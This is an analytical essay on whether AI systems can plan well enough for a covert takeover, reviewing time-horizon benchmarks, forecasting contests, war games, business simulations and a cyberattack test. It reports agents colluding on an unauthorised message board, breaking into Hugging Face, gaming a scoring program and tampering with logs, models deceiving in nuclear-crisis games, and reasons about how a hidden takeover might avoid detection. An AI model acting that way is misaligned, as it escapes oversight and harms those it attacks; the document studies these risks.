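An agent new to a company can partly make up for its lack of inside knowledge by reading the company's entire archive, which could take it a small fraction of the time a new employee would need. It would then know much that no newcomer does, but it would still miss whatever colleagues tell each other only in conversation, which may include who is suspicious of the agent. METR's tasks can't measure how well an agent gathers and uses such knowledge over months, because the agent starts each task afresh.

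This gap matters more as horizons get longer. METR observes in its January note that most months-long human projects require collaboration. A three-year horizon could mean that an AI can replace a person on a three-year project if a manager gives it the usual feedback, or that it can do the whole project alone. METR says there is no right answer, because none of the tasks involves several rounds of interaction with a human.

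Whether an AI needs advice matters a lot for loss of control. If it needs a manager's advice every month, the manager has 36 chances in three years to notice something wrong, but if it needs no advice, the manager might have none.

Lee calculates that timing one person on a single 160-hour task would cost METR at least $8,000, and many experienced programmers would have to leave their jobs to do it. Timing someone on a task that first requires months of getting to know an organisation would cost far more.

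### Why should length measure planning?

Even if METR solved all these problems and built a task suite with opponents, hard choices and months of context, it would still need a reason to think that the time a task takes people indicates how much planning it requires. Copying out a telephone directory takes weeks but requires no foresight, while persuading a suspicious guard to open a door might take five minutes and require a lot.

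METR's rule that a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are not a thousand-hour task also means that the directory is not a long task, because it is a very short task repeated many times. But applying the rule requires someone to decide what counts as one task before measuring its length. That is easy enough for a program that either works or doesn't, but much harder for a political campaign, which is partly a single plan and partly thousands of separate conversations.

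Another reason to doubt that task horizons capture strategic planning is that the length of the tasks people can finish doesn't distinguish great generals from mediocre ones. A defender of the measure can answer that AI systems have different weaknesses from people, so task length could still distinguish AI agents from one another. Working memory, for example, helps explain why some people reason better than others, but it might explain almost nothing about differences between minds that all had enormous memories.

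Success on long tasks may also be evidence of planning. If an agent can choose between ten actions at each step, there are 100,000 possible sequences of five steps and ten billion of ten. An agent that succeeds on long tasks must have some way of avoiding almost all the bad sequences, and looking ahead is an obvious one.

Feedback is another way to shrink the search, and a far easier one. If the repair agent can test each action immediately and undo it when it fails, it needs at most ten tries per step, or 100 tries for the ten-step job. That makes the search a hundred million times smaller without any improvement in foresight. In METR's tasks, the agent can mostly recover from mistakes and can often test its work as it goes. Success on a long task is therefore weaker evidence of planning than it would be if the agent had only one try.

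The usual reply is that the trend doesn't need a theory behind it. Researchers found that language models predict text better as they grow, and that this improvement goes along with better performance on many other tasks. Nobody derived that connection from first principles, yet it has been very useful. Task horizons have also grown at a fairly steady rate for years, and it would be odd to ignore this just because nobody can fully explain it.

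This argument gives good support for using horizons to forecast software work but little support for using them to forecast strategy, because an empirical pattern supports predictions only about things reasonably similar to what people have measured. Horizons already differ greatly between fields. The METR note reports that they are about the same for mathematics as for software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

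Even within software, a task's length doesn't always predict whether a model will succeed. On SWE-Lancer, a set of software jobs with known prices, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's chance of completing it. Price should be a decent guide to working time, and the METR note says the lack of correlation is still unexplained.

Task horizons are also hard to apply to strategy because, when two sides compete, the length of the task depends on the opponent. Beating a beginner at chess may take ten minutes, beating a strong player may take four hours, and most people will never beat a grandmaster however long they spend. Human working time therefore can't serve as a fixed measure of how hard it is to win. Chess ratings are based on who beats whom, and AI agents could be rated the same way, but such a rating isn't a number of hours, so it can't go on METR's chart of task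 horizons.

### The engineers behind the clock

Witkin disputes the hour figures themselves and objects that METR's human sample was small. HCAST relied on 140 engineers, whom METR recruited mainly through its employees' professional networks. He estimates that each HCAST task in the original study had only about three successful human attempts.

He also thinks the pay gave engineers a reason to work slowly, because they earned $50 to $100 an hour. But they also earned bonuses for completing a task and for being the fastest. Suppose an engineer earns $80 an hour on a task that takes people four hours on average. Completing it earns half the hourly rate times that average, or $160, and being the fastest earns another $320. A slow worker would have to spend four extra hours to make up for losing the second bonus. The scheme rewards engineers for working fast if they have a realistic chance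 of coming first and for working slowly if they don't, so it could plausibly distort the times in either direction.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested how much such errors could matter. METR's calculation treats the human time for each task as exact. The reanalysis treats it as uncertain, allows for failed attempts, and calculates how both affect the horizons and the trend.

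| Change to the calculation | Effect |
|---|---|
| Include uncertainty in the human times | Confidence intervals for horizons widen by 14% |
| Assume a systematic error as large as the differences between people | Horizons shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction |
| Take failed human attempts into account | Horizons rise by 28–47% |
| Any of the variations tried | Doubling time moves by less than 10% |

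Horizons can be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a five-hour horizon could be anything from about two hours to eleven and a half. Witkin is therefore largely right about individual horizons, but wrong to infer that we can learn almost nothing from the chart. The growth rate holds up under every variation ErnestScribbler tried, and METR's omission of failed attempts makes models look weaker, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the chart exaggerated AI progress.

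METR hasn't released the data needed to test for one possible bias. If it tended to give harder tasks to stronger engineers, the measured times for those tasks would be shorter than a typical professional would need. The strongest models' published horizons would then be too low, and the true trend would be steeper than the published one.

Witkin's other concern is that models may have been trained on the answers. About 34% of HCAST tasks have public solutions. He could match 35 of the 46 groups of tasks in the original study to METR's records. Of those, 11 consisted of tasks with public solutions, and another ten consisted of tasks that were themselves public. A model that has memorized the solution to an eight-hour problem can complete it without planning.

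The tasks from METR's own software are some evidence against memorisation, since they weren't public and agents still did about as well on them as the curve predicted from the contractors' times. If memorised answers were responsible for most of the agents' success, the agents should have done much worse on these tasks. The set was small, though, and the result doesn't rule out that memory helped on particular tasks in the main suite.

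### Nine minutes at Google, 16 at OpenAI

Automatic scoring is another reason to expect worse results outside the tests. The repair agent's software might pass every test and still be so tangled that its maintainers refuse to use it. A scoring program would miss this problem unless somebody had specified a check for it, but a person judging the work as a whole could count it against the agent. Developers can also train models on any task a program can grade. The METR note concludes that to avoid overstating real performance, METR would need test tasks more realistic than the ones AI companies use for training, which is hard.

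In 2026, OpenAI and Google published data on how often agents complete tasks of different lengths in their own research work. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, calculates 80% horizons of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He finds that benchmark horizons are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

These ratios imply benchmark horizons of roughly six and nine hours, which Naam estimated from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index because METR hadn't measured them. The longest measured 80% horizon he cites is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. Using that figure instead would reduce the gaps to about 27 times for Google and 15 times for OpenAI. Those ratios are probably too low, because newer models would presumably do better than Mythos Preview on METR's tasks.

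Familiarity with the project could explain much of the remaining gap. On METR's own software, contractors took five to 18 times as long as maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates refer to researchers who know the project, then at that ratio 16 minutes of their work would take one of METR's newcomers between 80 minutes and almost five hours. The nine-hour benchmark estimate would then be about two to seven times as long. Naam allows for up to a tenfold difference between newcomers and experts, and argues that the gaps are too large for this to explain. Something else probably does contribute, but its effect may be much smaller than his headline ratios suggest.

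For his OpenAI figure, Naam also raised the agents' success rates because researchers sometimes assign ambiguous or impossible tasks and agents' tools sometimes break. He says his overall conclusions don't depend much on this adjustment.

The measured horizon can depend a lot on whether impossible tasks are included. Suppose one task in ten is impossible. An agent must then complete 89% of the possible tasks to reach 80% overall. If success declines with task length as gradually as OpenAI's October data imply, this makes the agent's measured 80% horizon almost three times shorter. Removing impossible tasks is reasonable for measuring engineering ability, but it leaves out an important part of strategy, because a good planner should recognise an unclear or hopeless assignment and do something about it.

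Naam's strongest claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon has lagged behind benchmark trends. The success rates OpenAI published for March and October show how the gap can grow while agents improve quickly. The last two rows of this table come from fitting METR's formula to the two success rates for each month, again using the geometric midpoint of each range of task lengths.

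| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon more than doubles in seven months, while the 80% horizon barely changes. The odds of success improve most on the longer tasks, which flattens the curve and holds down its estimated success rate on short tasks. The METR note warns about this effect in METR's own figures. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so better performance on very long tasks can even lower the estimated 80% horizon.

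The October figure matches Naam's 16 minutes partly by luck, because it includes no adjustment for faulty tasks. The estimates are also sensitive to small changes in the data. If the March success rate on the longer tasks had been 12% instead of 13%, the 80% horizon would have appeared to shrink slightly by October. OpenAI's results for tasks of a few minutes would be much better evidence of reliability than a curve extended down from tasks of several hours.

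Unreliable agents can still be useful to people who can check their work, discard failed attempts and ask for new ones. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff.

An AI secretly preparing a takeover couldn't rely on retrying tasks where a failure might expose it. The 80% horizon is therefore more relevant to its chances than the 50% horizon, and a 99% horizon would be more relevant still. According to the METR note, measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, more than METR's entire suite contained in January 2026.

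## Direct tests of strategy

An AI preparing a takeover would have to predict what people will do, beat those who resist, and keep itself supplied with money and computers for as long as the plan takes. Bostrom's strategizing superpower covers all of these skills, but task horizons measure little of them. Researchers have tested AI systems on each skill separately, in forecasting tournaments, war games and simulated businesses. The results vary widely. By late 2026, AI systems forecast world events about as well as the best people, but in a test published in October, four of the five models ran a chain of vending machines worse than a simple set of rules did.

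### Forecasting world events

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Some of its questions are about how a data series, such as a share price, will continue, and others are about events and come from prediction markets. In October 2025, GPT-4.5 had a Brier score of 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who was off by about 14 percentage points on every question would score 0.02 worse than one who knew the exact probabilities.

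By July 2026 the gap had nearly closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best of them, from a company called Cassi AI, splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model weigh their reasoning. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would put the system at least this far behind about 41% of the time. So there is little evidence of a difference, though this doesn't prove they are equal.

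Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters in this comparison made their predictions in 2024, working mostly alone and seldom updating them, although they usually do better in teams. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the Forecasting Research Institute also acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable every month. The institute planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

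Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy prediction markets. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. An AI that copies the market would look like an excellent forecaster but would be little help with a secret plan, because there are no markets on the events the plan depends on, such as whether a particular guard will report a strange email.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, ran a test early in 2026 that avoids the problem of old human forecasts. Ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI bots answered the same 99 questions, and the bots couldn't see the professionals' answers. Metaculus chose the bots by their results on other questions, so luck on these 99 didn't affect the selection. A score of zero would mean the two teams did equally well. The bots scored −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, compared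 with −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025.

The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, so the best AI systems combined could match a team of professionals. Ranked individually, nine of the ten professionals finished ahead of every bot, so no single system had clearly caught up with a typical professional.

The Metaculus Cup, which is open to anyone, has changed even faster. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people took the first two places in the spring 2026 Cup and an AI came third. On 5 September an AI won for the first time, and others came second and fifth. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, and beat four start-ups that had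 raised more than $15 million between them.

The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and a Cup has only about fifty questions. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, compares recent tournaments to exhibition matches. So far AI and trained people look roughly level, so Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not pull meaningfully ahead looks doubtful but hasn't clearly failed.

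AI forecasters differ most from people in speed and price. A forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one AI company takes ten minutes and charges a few dollars. At $5 each, $10,000 would buy 2,000 AI forecasts, enough to compare many versions of a plan. Telling the Future argues that AI forecasters' capacity for research makes up for their weaker judgment. For example, one system read election results in Amharic from official Ethiopian documents to answer a single question.

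Good forecasts can also make money. One AI forecasting company reported a 6% gain in a few months on a $100,000 portfolio. One of the developers of another AI forecaster, Preseen, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, which Hindustan Times reports as the sixth-best return in the market's history. The 6% gain is probably closer to what an AI could earn, because the highest returns among many traders may be partly luck, and many who started with $35 presumably lost it.

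### "If I do this, what will they do?"

The forecasters in these tournaments hardly affect what they predict, but a planner needs conditional forecasts of what will happen if it takes a particular action. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that it did significantly worse on them. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind top superforecasters.

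Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a planner. Suppose inspectors mostly visit data centres they already suspect. A forecaster could then correctly say that a data centre is more likely to close if inspectors visit it, even if the visit itself has no effect. An AI deciding whether to avoid inspections would need to estimate the effect of the visit itself.

One way to estimate such an effect is to make a forecast for every combination of circumstances that might matter. Ten yes-or-no circumstances make 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human team but feasible for an AI. Nobody has shown how well this works. The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilizations, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing, and see what difference it makes.

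Habits that win tournaments may also be wrong for strategy. Metaculus tells its own bots, in their standard instructions, that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. That is sensible advice for predicting next quarter's car deliveries, but a takeover would break with the status quo, and people's responses to it would have few precedents. This approach already has trouble with AI progress. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, famous problems in mathematics, within the year. Astral Codex Ten lists this among many forecasts that underestimated AI.

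AI forecasts over several years remain almost untested because AI forecasters haven't existed long enough. A 2015 study led by Barbara Mellers found that human superforecasters could tell which events would happen as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Among these forecasters, greater skill extended foresight by about eight months. That is a much larger gain than in predicting weather or pinball, but it doesn't show that an even better forecaster would gain another eight months.

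### Diplomacy and nuclear crises

An AI can predict people well and still lose to them, so playing against people tests its strategy more directly. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private and then move simultaneously, so they have to judge whom to trust. Meta's Cicero played 40 games against people in an anonymous online league in 2022. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

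Cicero's language model handled the conversations, while a separate planning program predicted the other players' moves and chose Cicero's own. Cicero was therefore closer to a chess engine that could talk than to today's language-model agents. It beat people who were trying to win, but the game's rules limited what they could do, and none of them could switch it off.

Language models now decide strategy as well as communicate. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers through simulated crises. They played 21 games, with 329 turns in total. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next action, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. Its options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time,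 and sometimes an accident made an action more aggressive than the one the model had chosen.

| | Games without a deadline | Games with a deadline | All games against rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 wins, 0 losses | 2 wins, 4 losses | 67% won |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 wins, 4 losses | 6 wins, 2 losses | 50% won |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 win, 3 losses | 3 wins, 5 losses | 33% won |

GPT-5.2 was cautious when a game had no deadline and much more aggressive when it faced defeat by a fixed date. It lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. If those six wins had fallen at random among the 12 games, it would have lost all four games without a deadline only about 3% of the time. The change is probably real, but the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have caused it.

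The models were reasonably good at predicting each other in games without a deadline. On a scale where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war, Claude's predictions were off by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. They did worse when an opponent changed its behaviour. Gemini lost after predicting that GPT-5.2 would show restraint, even though it had noted that GPT-5.2's empty threats might hide a real strike.

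Some of this behavior looks like Bostrom's treacherous turn. When little was at stake, Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time, but once a crisis reached the nuclear level, it usually acted more aggressively than it had announced. In one game, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns and then launched a nuclear campaign on the last one.

Payne reads both patterns as the models deliberately managing their reputations. A simpler explanation for GPT-5.2 is that it was cautious by habit and changed course when time was running out. Its public signal on the last turn matched the campaign it chose, and an accident then turned the campaign into all-out war. The models also had to choose a signal and an action separately on every turn, so they didn't have to think of deception on their own.

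In all 21 games, no model chose any of the eight options that ranged from a minor concession to complete surrender. Never conceding would be a serious weakness in a secret takeover, where an AI would often have to give up something small to avoid suspicion. But the instructions to lead a country in a crisis might have led the models to treat concessions as defeat, so they might well be more flexible in other settings.

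No people played, so the win rates only rank the three models against each other. An earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues did include people. As Payne summarises it, language models in a crisis between the United States and China were significantly more aggressive than national security experts, were highly sensitive to how the scenario was worded, and hardly adjusted to different kinds of opponent. The newer models Payne tested seem better at telling opponents apart. Neither study shows whether they could beat the experts.

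### Running a business for months

Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025) tested strategy over a long period, including whether a model could avoid running out of money. It gave the model one simulated vending machine and $500, and left it to order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with about $2,200 on average, while the one person who tried the task ended with $844. In its best run, the model detected that sales were higher at weekends.

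Its runs varied enormously, however. In the shortest, it couldn't get its products into the machine. It searched for a support team that didn't exist and sent urgent emails about imminent failure. Less than a quarter of the way through a log of 1,076 messages, it announced that the business had closed. When the simulation kept charging fees, the model sent an emergency complaint about them. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between such breakdowns and when the model's working memory filled up, so more memory alone probably wouldn't have prevented them.

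Anthropic tried something similar with real goods and customers. In 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month and lost money. Staff talked it into discounts, it sold metal cubes for less than they cost, and it once claimed it would deliver orders in person wearing a blazer. Newer models did better in a second phase later that year, although people could still talk them into bad deals. The customers were only mildly adversarial, and most were having fun, so an AI that gives in to them would be unlikely to hold out against a determined investigator.

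The newest test is much harder than the original vending machine test. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts each model in charge of 20 machines with a shared warehouse for 180 simulated days. The model starts with 40,000 yuan and chooses among 1,372 products. Orders take three days to arrive, some stock expires after 30 days, and selling an expired item brings a fine of 1,000 yuan. Shi and colleagues based customer demand on six months of sales records from real machines, but assumed how sensitive customers are to price.

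Restocking shows why this takes planning. Each visit to a machine costs 35 yuan, so a round of all 20 costs 700, and daily rounds would use up the starting money in 57 days if nothing sold. If the shop earns two yuan on each drink, a visit has to lead to 18 extra sales to pay for itself. Visiting less often saves money but leaves shelves empty, and the model gets no data on how many customers left without buying anything.

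Shi and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3-Flash, each at its highest reasoning setting. Four of the five earned less than a program with fixed rules for ordering and restocking. This program plans no better than the simple trading program from our earlier comparison. Its designers presumably knew how the simulation worked, which may have helped it, but the models had six simulated months of sales data and a notebook for recording what they learned.

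The kind of failure has changed since 2025. The 2025 model stopped managing its business altogether, whereas the models Shi and colleagues describe kept managing theirs, but not well. They attempted things they couldn't carry out, committed to too much stock or the wrong stock, and failed to use what they learned to make better decisions. A model that no longer breaks down can carry on with a plan for much longer, even if the plan is poor. However, nobody tried to stop these businesses, and customers who found an empty machine just left.

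### Thirty-two steps with nobody defending

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests whether models can carry out a long attack on a simulated company network. A complete attack takes 32 steps, most of which depend on earlier ones. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

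Nobody was defending the network, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. Completing all 32 steps 30% of the time corresponds to a success rate of about 96% per step. If a defender also had a 5% chance of noticing and removing the intruder at each step, the chance of getting through all 32 unnoticed would be about 19%, and the chance of a complete attack would fall from 30% to about 6%. A stealthier model would do better than this and a model that ignored alarms would do worse, but the test doesn't measure that difference.

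### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The break-in was an accident, so nobody had made the target easy for them. OpenAI let three outside researchers spend a total of six days on its premises to find out what the agents had been doing. The researchers published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

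About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, writes in a summary with the same title that the agents found a way to cheat on every task in the test within four hours. They then spent days working together to get the scoring program to accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

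According to METR, the many agents involved seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked. Their goal was therefore short-term, to score well on the test they were taking, and they seem to have had no other use for Hugging Face. The investigators' findings show little sign of long-range strategy and don't point to a plan for the months after the test.

That is less reassuring than it sounds, because the agents acquired access they weren't supposed to have, cooperated without permission and tried to hide evidence. Bostrom expected an AI to do much of this in pursuit of almost any goal. The agents did it within a few days, with only a test score as a motive. The attack also resembles Karnofsky's scenario, in which large numbers of AIs make up for the lack of a brilliant strategist. But about 500 agents on the board took no part in the attack, so copies of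 similar models don't automatically all join in.

The agents also faced real opposition, though it was not very alert. The attack ended on 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it three days later. According to OpenAI's report on the incident, the company did not find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible. People regained control, and the agents don't seem to have prepared for that, but a system with longer-term goals could have used the week between the end of the attack and OpenAI's discovery.

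One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last one we get. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, which republished the post, suggests a simpler explanation, that the agents were trying very hard to complete their task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator helped them do it. Both can be right. If trying hard at an ordinary task is enough to produce this behaviour, developers can't prevent it just by ensuring their models have no long-term goals.

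### The October 2026 review of the evidence

Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as strategic deception and autonomous replication. Long-term planning is not one of the eight, and the closest is agency, which includes making and carrying out plans. They judge it "weakly plausible" that AI has this property, meaning that there is evidence for it but the evidence has serious weaknesses, not that it has a particular probability.

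Two of the three studies that support this judgment come from METR. One is the original paper on time horizons. The other compares horizons across fields, and the reviewers considered it too indirect a measure of agency to support more than speculation. So the review's evidence on planning includes the same measurements whose relevance to strategy is in dispute. Uuk and colleagues recognise this problem and warn that a model's ability to carry out programming tasks alone doesn't show that it could do the same in very different and more dangerous areas.

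The reviewers estimate that stricter reviewers would call the evidence on agency speculative, and more generous ones would call the property highly plausible. The review covers only systems up to mid-2025, so it includes none of the 2026 results described here.

Its comments on self-preservation may be more useful for judging strategy. The studies it covers put models in a sudden crisis, such as an imminent shutdown, and watched how they reacted. None tested whether a model would make the early preparations that Bostrom's covert phase requires, such as acquiring resources or hiding its abilities long before any threat appeared. Uuk and colleagues add that realistic tests of the most dangerous properties may be impossible to run responsibly, so such evidence may always be limited.

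| Part of strategy | Test | Result | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting events | ForecastBench and Metaculus tournaments, 2026 | About level with the best people; an AI won the September Metaculus Cup | Forecasts over several years, and reliable forecasts of how people would respond to the AI's own actions |
| Negotiating with rivals | Diplomacy, 2022 | Cicero ranked in the top 10% of players | Rivals who can change the rules or switch the AI off |
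| Handling a crisis | 21 simulated nuclear crises, 2026 | Models deceived and often predicted each other, but misjudged sudden changes and never made concessions | The same models against human experts |
| Managing resources | 20 simulated vending machines for 180 days, 2026 | Four of five models did worse than fixed rules | Managing resources in secret, or while someone tries to cut them off |
| Carrying out a long operation | A 32-step attack on a simulated network, 2026 | Complete success in three of ten attempts | An active defender |
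| Combining these skills | None; the nearest case is the Hugging Face incident, 2026 | About 700 agents cooperated for days to get a better test score | A goal that lasts for months, against people who know about the AI and are trying to stop it |
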